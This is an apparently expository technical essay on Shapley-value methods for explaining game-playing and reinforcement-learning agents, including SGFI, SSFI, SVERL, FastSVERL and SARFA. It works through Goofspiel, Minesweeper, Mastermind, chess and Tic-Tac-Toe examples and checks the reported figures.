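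The total is, by the efficiency axiom, the return that the target player loses when she can see none of the four features. We can check it without running the experiment, and the check also identifies the unit of payoff, which Fujii doesn't state. A player who sees only her own hand plays her five cards in an order unrelated to the prizes, so all 120 ways of pairing her cards with the prizes are equally likely. An opponent who copies the centre card wins in 104 of the 120 pairings, loses in 11 and ties in 5. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the opponent's average payoff is (104 − 11)/120 = 0.775 per game. Measured in points, the opponent's average margin is 4.

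A cleverer opponent might do better than the copier, so the exact SGFI values must add up to at least 0.775 if the payoff is a win or a loss, and to at least 4 if it is the margin in points. The reported 0.790 only fits wins and losses. The scale can't run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, because a player who starts from an even game can lose at most 0.5 on that scale. Fujii ran the experiment in OpenSpiel, a software library of games whose documentation gives −1 and +1 as the lowest and highest payoffs for win-or-loss games such as tic-tac-toe. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) also scores Goofspiel by wins and losses, reporting payoffs as win percentages.

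On this scale, an importance of 0.1 means five more wins and five fewer losses per hundred games. Center's importance of 0.298 means about fifteen more wins and fifteen fewer losses, averaged over the orders in which the features could become visible.

These numbers apply to one set of rules. *Efficient Deviation Types* includes five-card versions in which the prizes always appear in ascending or descending order, so a player can tell from the number of cards in her hand which prize is up and which are still to come. In these versions, Center and Deck would matter as much as ever to her choice of bid, but their SGFI would be exactly zero, because SGFI measures what a player gains by being shown a fact and she would already know both.

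### Why testing one feature at a time misleads

Fujii also tried two simpler measures. The first compares the return with one feature visible to the return with none. Showing only Opponent or only Point barely improved the return, which would suggest that neither matters. The second measure hides one feature and leaves the other three visible. The return was about the same whichever feature was hidden, which would suggest that all four matter equally.

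Fujii's 2021 paper on the same five-card game points out that Opponent and Point become useful only once Center or Deck is visible, because the player can then plan which prizes to win and which to give up.

The other measure fails because the features largely imply one another. In the four-card position from the first section, the player holds 1, 2 and 4, Center is 3, Deck is {1, 4}, Opponent is {1, 2, 3} and Point is −2. She can work out any one of these four features if it is hidden, but not if all four are. If we hide Center, she can tell from Deck that the 2 and the 3 have left the pile, and from Point that the prize she lost was the 2, so the 3 must be in the centre. If we hide Deck, she can again tell from Point that the first prize was the 2, which leaves 1 and 4 in the pile. If we hide Opponent, she knows that she bid her 3 and lost, so the opponent must have bid the 4. If we hide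 Point, she can work out the score from the cards.

The Shapley value also counts the cases in between. With four features, each one comes first in a quarter of the joining orders, last in a quarter, and second or third in half. Opponent adds almost nothing when it comes first, and according to Fujii's 2021 results, a player who sees everything except Opponent does almost as well as one who sees everything. Nearly all of Opponent's Shapley value of 0.096 must therefore come from the orders where it is second or third. It must add about 0.19 on average in those orders, a considerable effect that both of the simpler measures miss.

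SGFI can also be a poor guide to choosing a set of features. Center and Deck have the highest values, but in the 2021 results, a player who sees Center with either Opponent or Point does better than one who sees Center and Deck, probably because Center and Deck overlap so much. A coach who wants a beginner to watch two things should therefore compare the returns for pairs, which the SGFI calculation has already produced, instead of taking the top two features from the table.

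### How much error the values contain

Goofspiel is symmetric, so a target player with all four features can't get more than 0 against an opponent who plays perfectly. In Fujii's experiment, the target player got slightly more than 0. Fujii attributes this to the two players learning at different speeds. The four features merge histories that differ only in ways that no longer matter, while the opponent has to learn what to do after each history separately. After 10 million timesteps, the opponent was still making mistakes that the target player could exploit.

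The surplus itself does little harm to the ranking. The return with all features visible enters every feature's Shapley value with the same weight of 1/4, so an error in it raises all four values equally. But the same slow learner was the opponent in the other fifteen games too, and errors there don't cancel. The difference between Point and Opponent works out as

$$\phi_P-\phi_O=\tfrac13\bigl[v(P)-v(O)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(CP)-v(CO)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(DP)-v(DO)\bigr]+\tfrac13\bigl[v(CDP)-v(CDO)\bigr],$$

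where *v*(*CP*), for example, is the return with Center and Point visible. The reported difference is 0.005, so an error of 0.015 in the return for Point alone would be enough to erase it. For the difference of 0.003 between Center and Deck, an error of 0.009 would do. Fujii gives a single value for each feature without a range of error, so there is no good reason to think that Point matters more than Opponent, or Center more than Deck. The gap between the two pairs is much safer. To put Point level with Deck, the errors in the four brackets would have to average 0.194.

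Anyone repeating the experiment could reduce the problem by running each abstraction several times with different random draws. After training, they could also replace the half-trained opponent with one that plays the best reply to the target player's fixed strategy, which a program can compute, and record the return against it. This return can never exceed the true *v*(*S*), so the only remaining error is that the target player may have failed to find her best strategy. Fujii's 2021 paper measured exploitability for the abstractions, but as an average over both players, so it mixes the opponent's mistakes with the target player's. The derivation above also shows that adding a feature can't lower *v*(*S*), so whenever the measured return falls after a feature is added, at least one of the two results is wrong.

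### Players who forget

CFR's convergence guarantee assumes perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done, in order. Formally, all positions in an information set must share the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions. Merging breaks this rule. A player who sees only Center and holds 1, 4 and 5 knows she has spent her 2 and 3, but not which she bid first or what she was bidding for. Even a player with all four features forgets the order of her bids, although that order doesn't affect the rest of the game.

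With imperfect recall, as Lanctot and colleagues explain, CFR still reduces the regret at each information set, but the sum of those regrets no longer limits the regret for the whole game. For example, suppose a player chooses *a* or *b*, forgets which, and then chooses *g* or *h*. She gets 1 for *a* followed by *g* or for *b* followed by *h*, and −9 for the other two combinations. She could guarantee 1 by always playing *a* and then *g*. But if she starts by choosing at random both times, *a* and *b* look equally good, and so do *g* and *h*. All the regrets are zero, so CFR doesn't change her strategy, and her average return stays at −4. Sampling might break this tie, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) describes a two-player game in which CFR can settle on a strategy that is arbitrarily worse than the best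 available one, depending on a single payoff.

Lanctot and colleagues proved that CFR remains safe under some kinds of forgetting. In their example, a poker game with dice, each player privately rolls one die before each of two betting rounds and afterwards remembers only the sum. Forgetting the separate rolls is harmless because the payoffs depend only on the sum and the opponent never saw the dice. One condition of their theorem is that the opponent can't distinguish the situations the player has merged. SGFI seems to violate this condition for every subset of features, including the full set, because the opponent still sees and remembers every prize and bid.

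So there is no proof that Fujii's sixteen solutions are close to the best strategies, but there is some evidence. CFR has done well in practice on versions of Texas Hold'em poker with imperfect recall, and Fujii's 2021 paper cites such results while acknowledging that the proofs don't apply. The return is also close to 0 with everything visible, as it should be, and the loss with nothing visible is consistent with the minimum of 0.775, though the other fourteen returns can't be checked this way.

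The argument that extra features can't lower the return still holds, since it relies only on a player being able to ignore what she sees. However, *v*(*S*) is then best read as the highest return that a forgetful player can guarantee, and computing it exactly may be very hard. Lanctot and colleagues note that even deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can secure a given payoff is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-complete problems.

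We could restore perfect recall, and with it CFR's guarantee, by letting the target player remember every value she has seen of the visible features. But this would change what the features mean. A player who remembers every centre card knows what is left in the deck, and one who remembers the deck from round to round can see which card has just left it. Center and Deck would then give the same information throughout the game. Fujii's values therefore describe a player who decides from what is on the table now, which is probably close to how a casual player behaves but not to how an expert does.

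### Where the measure stops working

Each additional feature doubles the number of games to solve. Fujii's four features needed 160 million timesteps in total, and the twelve yes-or-no features from the previous section would need about 41 billion at the same rate. Sampling only some joining orders would reduce the number of games but add error.

Large games are a problem even with few features, because the opponent has to keep all of her information sets. Fujii suggests CFR-BR, a variant of CFR in which the opponent computes best replies instead of learning. The 2021 paper proposes Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to estimate regrets from the visible features. D'Orazio and colleagues found that the best rule for turning estimated regrets into probabilities depends on how large the estimation errors are. This is a reason for caution, because if a network estimates regrets well with some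 features visible and badly with others, the difference could be mistaken for feature importance.

Fujii also points out that the method is hard to apply when the legal moves almost identify the situation. In chess, the legal moves reveal where most of the player's own pieces are, so merging positions with the same legal moves would hide very little information.

SGFI also assumes an opponent who exploits every weakness, so a feature can be worth far more or less against an ordinary player. If an opponent always bids her highest card for prizes above 3 and her lowest card otherwise, Center and Opponent together reveal her next bid exactly, and seeing her hand would be much more useful than its SGFI of 0.096 suggests. Conversely, some of the value of seeing the score or the cards may come from blocking clever replies that a beginner would never find.

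Outside two-player zero-sum games, more information can make a player worse off. Suppose a seller owns a sealed box that is equally likely to be empty or full. A full box is worth 8 to her and 12 to a buyer, an empty one is worth nothing to either, and the price is fixed at 5. If neither can look inside, they trade, because the seller gets 5 for something worth 4 to her on average and the buyer pays 5 for something worth 6 to him. If the buyer knows that the seller can look, he refuses, because she would only sell an empty box. The seller's expected return drops from 5 to 4, so the feature "contents of the box" has an importance of −1. Ignoring what she sees wouldn't help, because she can't convince the buyer that she is ignoring it. In a two-player zero-sum game she wouldn't need to convince her opponent, because he would already be trying to hurt her as much as he could. More information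 can also hurt a player in games with three players, such as some of the Goofspiel versions in *Efficient Deviation Types*, because the other two may start to treat each other differently.

### Other descriptions of a game

SGFI takes a lot of computation to describe a game, and some methods that need less cover many more games. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) defines 428 "concepts" for describing games in Ludii, a software system that can run a wide variety of board games. The concepts use the vocabulary of players and designers and fall into seven categories, such as equipment, rules and mathematics. Some are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the game involves chance, and others are numbers, such as how many sites the board has.

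Ludii reads many of the concepts directly from the rules and measures others by playing the game and counting what happens. In 10,000 random games of Havannah, in which players try to connect parts of a board or form a loop, 73% of the endings were loops and 27% were connections. Piette and colleagues warn that such figures depend on who is playing, and that better players might produce a very different ratio. The concepts make it easy to compare hundreds of games by what they contain and how they tend to go. But they don't show which information a player needs, so they can't replace SGFI. They could still help researchers find out what kinds of games make a feature like the score important.

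Piece values in chess come closer to a measure of importance. Researchers have estimated them for variants such as chess without castling. They took games that DeepMind's AlphaZero program played against itself and fitted a formula that predicts the result from the difference in pieces. Unlike SGFI, these values depend on how one program plays. They also measure how much having a knight helps a player, whereas SGFI would measure how much knowing that the knight is there helps. The two can differ greatly. Losing a queen usually decides the game, but telling a player where a queen is would not help her, because both players can already see the whole board.

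## Measuring which features one agent uses in a decision

SGFI values are the same whichever program is playing, so to learn why a particular program bid its 2, we have to see how its bids change when the features change. Fujii's SSFI does this for one situation at a time, measuring changes in the probability of each bid, not in the return.

### How SSFI works

SSFI requires no further training and no new solution of the game. Anyone who can look up the agent's bid probabilities can compute it:

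1. Draw situations at random from all the information sets with the same legal moves as the one to explain, and average the agent's bid probabilities in them. This average is the baseline, φ<sub>0</sub>.
2. Choose a feature to measure, draw one more situation with the same legal moves (the alternative), and put the features in a random order.
3. Construct two situations. In both, features earlier in the order than the measured one keep their real values, and later features take their values from the alternative. The measured feature has its real value in the first situation and the alternative's value in the second.
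4. Subtract the agent's bid probabilities in the second situation from those in the first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times for each feature and average the differences.

For example, in one four-card position the agent holds 1, 2 and 4, Center is 3, Deck is {1, 4} and Opponent is {1, 2, 3}. To measure Center, we draw an alternative with Center 2, Deck {1, 4} and Opponent {2, 3, 4}, and the random order Opponent, Center, Deck. Both constructed situations then have the real Opponent and the alternative's Deck, but Center is 3 in the first and 2 in the second. If the agent bids its 2 with probability 0.81 in the first and 0.40 in the second, this pass contributes +0.41 to Center's average for bidding the 2.

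Another alternative might have Deck {2, 3}. The first situation would then have the 3 both in the centre and in the pile, which can't happen. When a situation is impossible, SSFI uses the baseline instead of the agent's bid. Apart from this substitution, the result is the Shapley value with marginal hiding.

### Fujii's first decision

Fujii trained the agent for this example with a million timesteps of CFR on the four-card game, hiding nothing. Its average exploitability was 0.006, so it played close to an equilibrium. With a million samples for the baseline and a million passes for the features, Fujii obtained these values:

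| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.5% | 35.3% | 32.2% |
| Center | −16.3 | +16.1 | +0.2 |
| Deck | −9.6 | +16.9 | −7.3 |
| Opponent | −6.5 | +12.7 | −6.2 |
| Agent's bid | 0.1% | 81.0% | 18.9% |

Each column starts with the agent's average probability of making that bid with this hand, then adds each feature's contribution to reach the probability in this decision. For card 2, this is 35.3 + 16.1 + 16.9 + 12.7 = 81.0. Each feature's row adds up to zero, because a feature that makes one bid more likely must make the others less likely by the same total.

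The rows show more than a single ranking would. Center moves about 16 percentage points of probability from the 1 to the 2 and barely changes the probability of the 4. Deck lowers the probability of both the 1 and the 4. Its value of −7.3 for card 4 is consistent with the explanation a player would probably give, that the agent is saving its 4 for the 4-point prize still in the pile. But the value is for the whole deck {1, 4}, so it doesn't separate the effect of the 4 from that of the 1. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal an agent's internal reasoning, and that people easily read reasons into them.

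### When the values don't add up

In the second decision, the agent holds 1 and 4, Center is 3, Deck is {4}, Opponent is {3, 4} and Point is +3. Fujii reports a baseline of 49.5% for card 1, followed by +5.4 for Center, +4.5 for Deck, +3.8 for Opponent and +4.2 for Point. These add up to 67.4%, but the table gives the agent's bid as 67.0%. The column for card 4 adds up to 32.6%, but the table gives 33.0%.

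Efficiency requires the baseline and the feature values to add up to the agent's actual probability, so anyone can quickly check a published table by adding its figures. The gap here is small, but rounding alone can't explain it, because six figures rounded to one decimal place can be off by at most 0.05 each, or 0.3 together.

Sampling error is possible but unlikely. The average of a million differences, each between −1 and +1, has a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points. For the baseline, the limit is 0.05 points. If Fujii sampled the four features separately, the standard error of the sum is therefore at most about 0.2 points, and reaching that limit would require nearly every difference to be close to −1 or +1. In the first decision, all three columns add up exactly, which also suggests that the sampling error is small.

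Substituting the baseline can't explain the gap either. If we start from the alternative and change its features to their real values one at a time, each situation along the way ends one step and starts the next, so its value is added once and subtracted once. The value cancels whether the situation is a real bid or the baseline. The substitution can therefore move credit between features, but on average it can't change the total.

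A more likely cause is that the four features don't identify a single information set. The agent won both earlier rounds, beating the opponent's 1 with its 2 and the opponent's 2 with its 3. These wins could have come in either order, and so could the prizes 1 and 2, which makes four histories with the same hand and feature values. The agent learned what to do after each history separately, so its bids may differ slightly between them. SSFI draws from all four, so the sum should equal the average bid over them, but the 67.0% may be the bid after just one. In the first decision, only one history fits the features, which would explain why those columns add up. Fujii doesn't discuss the gap, and a misprint is also possible. Printing the agent's bids after the four histories would settle the question.

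### What the substitution does to the credit

The substitution does not affect the total, but it has a large effect on the individual values in the first decision. Forty-eight information sets have the hand 1, 2 and 4, since there are four possible first prizes, four possible bids by the opponent and three possible next prizes. If we combine the real centre card with a deck from one of these sets, or the real deck with a centre card from one of them, half of the combinations are impossible.

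Let *v*(*C*), *v*(*D*), *v*(*CO*) and *v*(*DO*) be the agent's average bid when only the features in brackets have their real values. The difference between the Shapley values of Center and Deck is

$$\phi_C-\phi_D=\tfrac12\bigl[v(C)-v(D)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(CO)-v(DO)\bigr].$$

In all four terms, exactly one of Center and Deck is real, so half the draws are impossible and contribute the baseline. The baselines cancel in the subtraction, leaving half of the real difference. For card 1, Center has −16.3 and Deck −9.6, a difference of 6.7 points. Averaging only over combinations that exist would give a difference of 13.4. Fujii's table therefore understates how much the two features differ in their effect on the agent's bids.

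### Situations the agent never reaches

Beechey and colleagues call their framework Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). Like SSFI, its behaviour explanation divides an action's probability among the features. It uses conditional hiding, which weights each situation by how often the agent visits it, whereas SSFI gives equal weight to every information set with the right legal moves, including those the agent never reaches.

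They also outline a sampling method for SVERL that resembles SSFI. It puts the features in random order, draws two situations from the agent's actual play and takes the difference between their action probabilities. One situation must match the situation being explained on the measured feature and all features earlier in the order, while the other only needs to match on the earlier features. Both situations are always possible, but they may differ from each other in later features as well as the measured one.

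The copying strategy shows how much the weighting matters. Take the earlier position in which it holds 1, 2 and 4 and bids the 4 to match the centre card. In a quarter of the 48 information sets with this hand, the centre card is the 3, which the copier has already spent. It never gets into that position, yet SSFI needs to know what it would bid there. Its programmer might have written "otherwise bid the highest card" or "otherwise bid the lowest", and nobody watching it play from the start could tell which. The explanations come out as follows:

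| Method | Baseline | Center | Deck | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional hiding, weighted by visits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| SSFI, copier otherwise bids highest | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| SSFI, copier otherwise bids lowest | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Center's value doubles between the last two rows because of a line of code that never runs. Deck also gets 1/4 in both rows, although the copier ignores it. Ordinary marginal hiding would have given deck zero, but here changing the deck can make a combination impossible, and the baseline then replaces the bid. An SSFI value above zero therefore does not prove that the agent uses a feature.

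The same problem may affect Fujii's agent. A quarter of the situations in its first baseline begin with the agent spending its 3 on a 1-point prize, which a strong strategy presumably does rarely. An agent's bids after a move it never makes don't affect its results, so training may not have made those bids sensible.

Weighting by visits avoids this, but the values then depend on which games went into the average, and therefore on how strong the opponents were. Equal weights don't have this drawback, and they include situations that an unusual opponent could bring about. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude situations that the agent's own strategy rules out and weight the rest equally.

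Visit-weighted values can also be counterintuitive. In one of Beechey and colleagues' examples, an agent walks clockwise around four squares, each with a number and a colour. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, and the agent always goes north from square 3 and west from square 4. With both features hidden, each direction has a probability of 1/4. For the decision on square 3, the number gets +0.625 for north and −0.375 for west, while the colour gets +0.125 for both. The colour's value for west is positive, even though the agent never goes west from square 3, because green makes west more likely when the number is unknown. A positive value means only that a feature points towards an action, and other features may outweigh it.

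### Minesweeper

SVERL's largest exact example is Minesweeper on a 4×4 grid with two mines. Beechey and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each move will eventually bring. The 16 squares are the features, and each is either unopened or shows the number of mines next to it. The game has about 175,000 states and 65,536 subsets of features, so one explanation can require about 11.5 billion terms. The researchers describe this as the limit of what they can feasibly compute exactly.

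They explain two consecutive decisions, in which the agent opens the square at (4,2) and then the one at (4,4). The square at (4,2) has the highest behaviour value both times. They say this is because several squares help to locate the first mine, but only the number at (4,2) determines where the second is. This seems right for the second decision, but in the first the agent hadn't opened (4,2) yet, so it had no number there to use. A simpler explanation is that the agent opens only unopened squares, so learning that (4,2) is unopened makes opening it more likely.

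A check that Beechey and colleagues ran for another purpose supports this explanation. In the second position, the unopened squares that hid mines had negative values in the explanation of the agent's expected return. A possible reason is that seeing these squares as unopened makes the agent more likely to open them and lose. To test this hypothesis, they computed how much each unopened square contributed to the probability of opening that same square. The contributions were positive in both positions.

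This rules out that the mined squares made the agent less likely to open them. It doesn't show that the effect is large enough to explain the negative values, since safe squares also made their own opening more likely. These increases were also measured with some of the board hidden from the agent. With the whole board visible, the agent opened (4,4), which was not a mine. A stricter test would multiply the change in the probability of opening each mine by the loss from hitting it, then compare the result with the values being explained. Still, the researchers used their interpretation to make a prediction about a different set of values and then checked it, which anyone using feature values can also do.

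### Learning the values with neural networks

Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL for games much larger than this. It uses two neural networks to learn the values instead of calculating them exactly. The first, described earlier, predicts the agent's action probabilities when some features are blank, and its output serves as the characteristic function *v*. The second takes a situation and an action and outputs a value for every feature at once.

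To train the second network, the program repeatedly draws a situation, an action and a subset *C* of the features. The values of the features in *C* should add up to what they achieve together, so the program adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

$$\Bigl(v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

It draws subsets with only one feature, or all but one, more often than those in between. These weights come from a known result that Shapley values minimise this average error among all values with the correct total. The network's values may have the wrong total, so the program divides the remainder equally among the *n* features:

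$$\phi_i\approx\hat\phi_i+\frac1n\Bigl(v(F)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in F}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

Agent B, a self-driving car, shows why the second step matters. It turns right with probability 0.5 if it sees nothing and 1 if it sees the direction, the distance or both. The only subsets to draw are the two single features, and the network fits both perfectly by giving each feature a value of 0.5. These values add up to 1, but the two features together raise the probability by only 0.5. The second step divides the remainder of −0.5 equally between the features, which lowers each value to the correct 0.25.

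Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method gives exact Shapley values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible fit. In practice, neither condition is certain. The sum check from Goofspiel can't detect errors here, because the correction forces the values to add up even when individual values are wrong.

Accuracy tests therefore require games small enough to compute the true values. The researchers used Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden code and after each guess learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. The features are the letters and clues on the board. A version with two-letter codes, two possible letters and two guesses has 8 features and 53 states. Over 20 training runs, all the networks they report on for this game reached a mean squared error below 0.01. They also found low errors for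 behaviour values in a version with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, about the largest for which they could compute exact values.

These results are encouraging, but 0.01 is not a strict limit. Its square root is 0.1, or ten percentage points of probability, and every feature in Fujii's second decision has a value smaller than that. The actual errors may be well below the limit. But in a game with 27 possible guesses, most values for most guesses are probably close to zero, so even a network that always output zero might have a low average error. Reporting that network's error too would make the test easier to judge.

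Errors in the first network also carry over to the second. The researchers found they could drop the first network and train the second directly on situations from the agent's play that matched the visible features. In the smallest game, this roughly halved the training and did about as well as using exact values of *v*. When they trained the first network on situations from earlier in the agent's training, the error was higher, because the earlier versions had visited different situations. Giving more weight to moves that the final agent would also make reduced the error but didn't remove it.

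The largest version of Mastermind had four-letter codes, three possible letters and six guesses. It had 36 features, at least 280 billion states and about 69 billion subsets of features. The first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million, about as many as the versions with 24 and 30 features needed. Nobody can compute the true values for a game this large, so the researchers report only that training stabilized reliably, which isn't evidence that the values are right.

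They do give one example. The agent had made four guesses, and its next was C C C B:

| Guess | Code | Right place | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A C A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | C C C C | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | C B C C | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B C C C | 2 | 2 |

The network assigned the most credit to guesses 2 to 4 and almost none to guess 1. Beechey and Şimşek consider this logical because guesses 2 to 4 show that the code has one B and three Cs, which they say makes guess 1 redundant.

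The first guess is also needed to work out the code. Guesses 2 to 4 leave two possible codes, C C B C and C C C B. Guess 1 had a C in the third position, and its clue shows that this C was in the right place. That rules out C C B C and leaves C C C B, the code that the agent went on to choose.

The clue from guess 1 may have a low value for at least three reasons. First, the agent may always try C C C B before C C B C, in which case it didn't use the clue. Second, the later guesses may carry the clue's information, because the agent chose them after seeing it. If those guesses occur only after that clue in the agent's own games, conditional hiding would spread the clue's credit over them. Third, the network may be wrong. One could test the first possibility by replacing the clue with the one that C C B C would have produced, leaving the rest of the board as it is, and seeing whether the agent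 changes its guess.

### Removing pieces in chess and Go

Before these methods, researchers often explained a game-playing agent's moves with perturbation-based saliency maps, which they made by changing one part of the position at a time and recording how the agent's evaluations changed. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) adapted this idea to explain a single move. Its method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the agent's score for each legal move.

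The main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. One earlier method rated each piece by how much the chosen move's score fell when that piece was removed. It highlighted White's queen, which has nothing to do with the trap, because removing the queen makes White's position much worse whatever the move. Another method compared the agent's overall evaluation, or its whole set of move probabilities, with and without each piece. It also highlighted a black pawn, because a different bishop move becomes attractive when that pawn is removed.

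SARFA tries to leave out both. It first converts the scores *Q* into shares:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},$$

where *s* is the position and *â* the chosen move. Let Δ*p* be the fall in this share when we remove a piece. SARFA then calculates the shares of the other moves among themselves, and measures how much they change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The piece's saliency is

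$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}.$$

This score is high only if removing the piece lowers the agent's rating of the chosen move in particular and barely changes how the other moves compare with each other.

Suppose the chosen move has a score of 2 and there are two other moves, each with a score of 1. Three removals might have these effects:

| Removed piece | Effect on the scores | Δ*p* | *K* | Saliency |
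|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | all three fall by 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | chosen move falls to 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | one other move rises to 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

SARFA reduces the queen's saliency to zero, but *K* only lowers the pawn's from 0.50 to 0.46. The reduction can be larger when there are more legal moves, though irrelevant pieces won't necessarily score near zero.

Puri and colleagues also applied SARFA to MiniGo, a Go program. In a position where Black had to rescue three stones, one earlier method highlighted almost every stone on the board. SARFA highlighted the four white stones that Black wanted to capture and the black stones around them.

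To test whether the maps help people, the researchers gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 strong amateur players, rated between 1600 and 2000. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two earlier methods. The researchers write that the maps that led to the 25% result were slightly better than no map, which contradicts their own figures. In a separate test, strong players marked the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than the earlier methods did.

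The gain from 57% to 72% is substantial, but a map that highlights the pieces involved in a winning move also gives people a hint. The study shows that SARFA finds pieces that help people solve the puzzle, which may differ from the pieces Stockfish's choice depended on.

SARFA has two weaknesses that the Shapley methods address. First, it removes only one piece at a time. If two knights protect the bishop, removing either changes little, so both may get a saliency near zero, as Center and Deck did in the two-card game when we hid them separately. Second, its scores range from 0 to 1, so they can't show that a piece counted against the chosen move, the way Deck counted against the 4 in Goofspiel. Beechey and colleagues add that some methods of this kind can give different explanations for two agents with identical outputs.

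SSFI and SVERL consider every combination of features and keep the sign, but they are harder to apply to chess. A board's 64 squares have about 18 billion billion subsets. Conditional hiding also needs positions from the agent's play that match on the visible squares, and games rarely repeat a position after the opening. FastSVERL would have to fill these gaps by generalising from similar positions, with no true values to check its estimates against. SARFA needs only one new set of scores per piece, so it is a useful way to start examining a chess move. If two pieces seem to do the same job, a user can then remove both and check whether the agent still chooses the move.

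## Measuring how features affect an agent's results and evaluations

Hiding a feature from an agent can change its move without making the move better or worse. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, although both routes are equally short.

A feature can also predict a result without affecting the agent's moves or the result itself. If the copying strategy is far behind in Goofspiel, a spectator can guess from the score that it will lose, even though the strategy doesn't use the score. SVERL therefore explains outcomes (the returns an agent actually gets) separately from predictions of those returns.

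### Outcome and prediction explanations

An outcome explanation divides the agent's expected return from a situation *s* among the features of *s*. The agent loses sight of some features whenever it is in *s* and plays normally everywhere else:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[G\;\big|\;\text{start in }s,\ \text{play }\sigma_C\text{ in }s\text{ and }\sigma\text{ elsewhere}\bigr].$$

Here *G* is the total reward from *s* onwards, σ is the agent's strategy, and σ<sub>*C*</sub> is its average behaviour over situations that match the visible features *C*, as in conditional hiding. A program can estimate this value by playing many games from *s*. Each time the agent is in *s*, the program draws a matching situation from the agent's usual play and makes the move the agent would choose there.

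In a prediction explanation, the agent sees everything and plays as usual. Only the estimate of its return has to do without some features:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v(s'),$$

where *v̂*(*s*′) is the estimated return from *s*′ with all features visible. The estimate can come from the agent itself or from an observer. Beechey and Şimşek can train the same kind of network for all three explanations by changing only the characteristic function.

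Beechey and colleagues compare the explanations on the self-driving car's two signs. The car loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching its destination. At the first sign, a right arrow with 10 miles, turning either way gets it there in two moves, for a return of 8. At the second, a left arrow with 2 miles, turning left returns 9, but turning right takes the car off the map and returns −1. With the second sign hidden, the car guesses and gets 4 on average. Either feature alone is enough to restore the 9. With conditional hiding, direction and distance have equal values throughout:

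| Sign | Behaviour, each feature | Outcome, each feature | Prediction, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right arrow, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left arrow, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The first sign affects the turn but not the return. Its prediction values are negative because a car at this sign can expect a return of 8, while the average over both signs is 8.5.

Outcome values can also be negative, if a feature misleads the agent when others are missing. In another of the paper's examples, an agent starts in one of two squares at the bottom of a grid. It should go east from the left square, and north from the right square and the two squares above it. The agent loses a point for each move, including attempts to leave the grid, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. From the right square, its return is 7 if it sees its column. If it sees neither its column nor its row, it goes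 north with probability 6/7, since that is its usual move, and its return falls only to 6.83. But if it sees only that it is in the bottom row, it might be in the left square, so the probability of going north drops to 2/3 and the return to 6.5. The column therefore has an outcome value of +1/3 and the row −1/6.

Beechey and colleagues found a similar effect in a taxi simulation. Before the taxi had picked up its passenger, being given the destination lowered its expected return. If the taxi was given the destination but not the passenger's location, it became more likely to drive towards the destination without the passenger.

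### A draw in Tic-Tac-Toe

In one Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent plays X against an opponent who never makes a mistake. A loss is worth −1 and a draw is worth 0. The opponent has two marks in a line, so the agent must take the bottom-centre square to avoid losing. The features are the nine squares, each of which is X, O or empty.

The agent also plays perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and its expected return is 0 from every position it reaches. The average over any set of those positions is also 0, so all nine prediction values are 0. In the outcome explanation, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, because hiding them makes the agent less likely to block.

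Any move except the block loses, so *v*<sub>out</sub>(*C*) is the probability that the agent blocks when the features in *C* are visible, minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every subset's value doesn't change any Shapley value, so the outcome values are the same as the behaviour values for the blocking move, once we exclude moves to occupied squares. The two explanations differ more when several moves are equally good or when some mistakes are worse than others.

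The zeros in the prediction explanation are correct, but they would be badly misleading as an explanation of why the agent survives. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier papers applied the SHAP software to an agent's value function, its estimate of future return. This is a prediction explanation with marginal hiding, so it doesn't explain how the agent behaves or what it achieves. The zeros also depend on the opponent. Against someone who sometimes misses a win, the expected return would vary between positions and some squares would help predict it, but the agent would still have to block.

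A simpler grid produces the opposite result. The agent should always go north, and its return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. When the agent is in the bottom row, the row feature has a prediction value of −0.5 because knowing it lowers the estimated return from 8.5 to 8. The feature's outcome value is 0 because the agent goes north whatever it can see.

### Three turns of Mastermind

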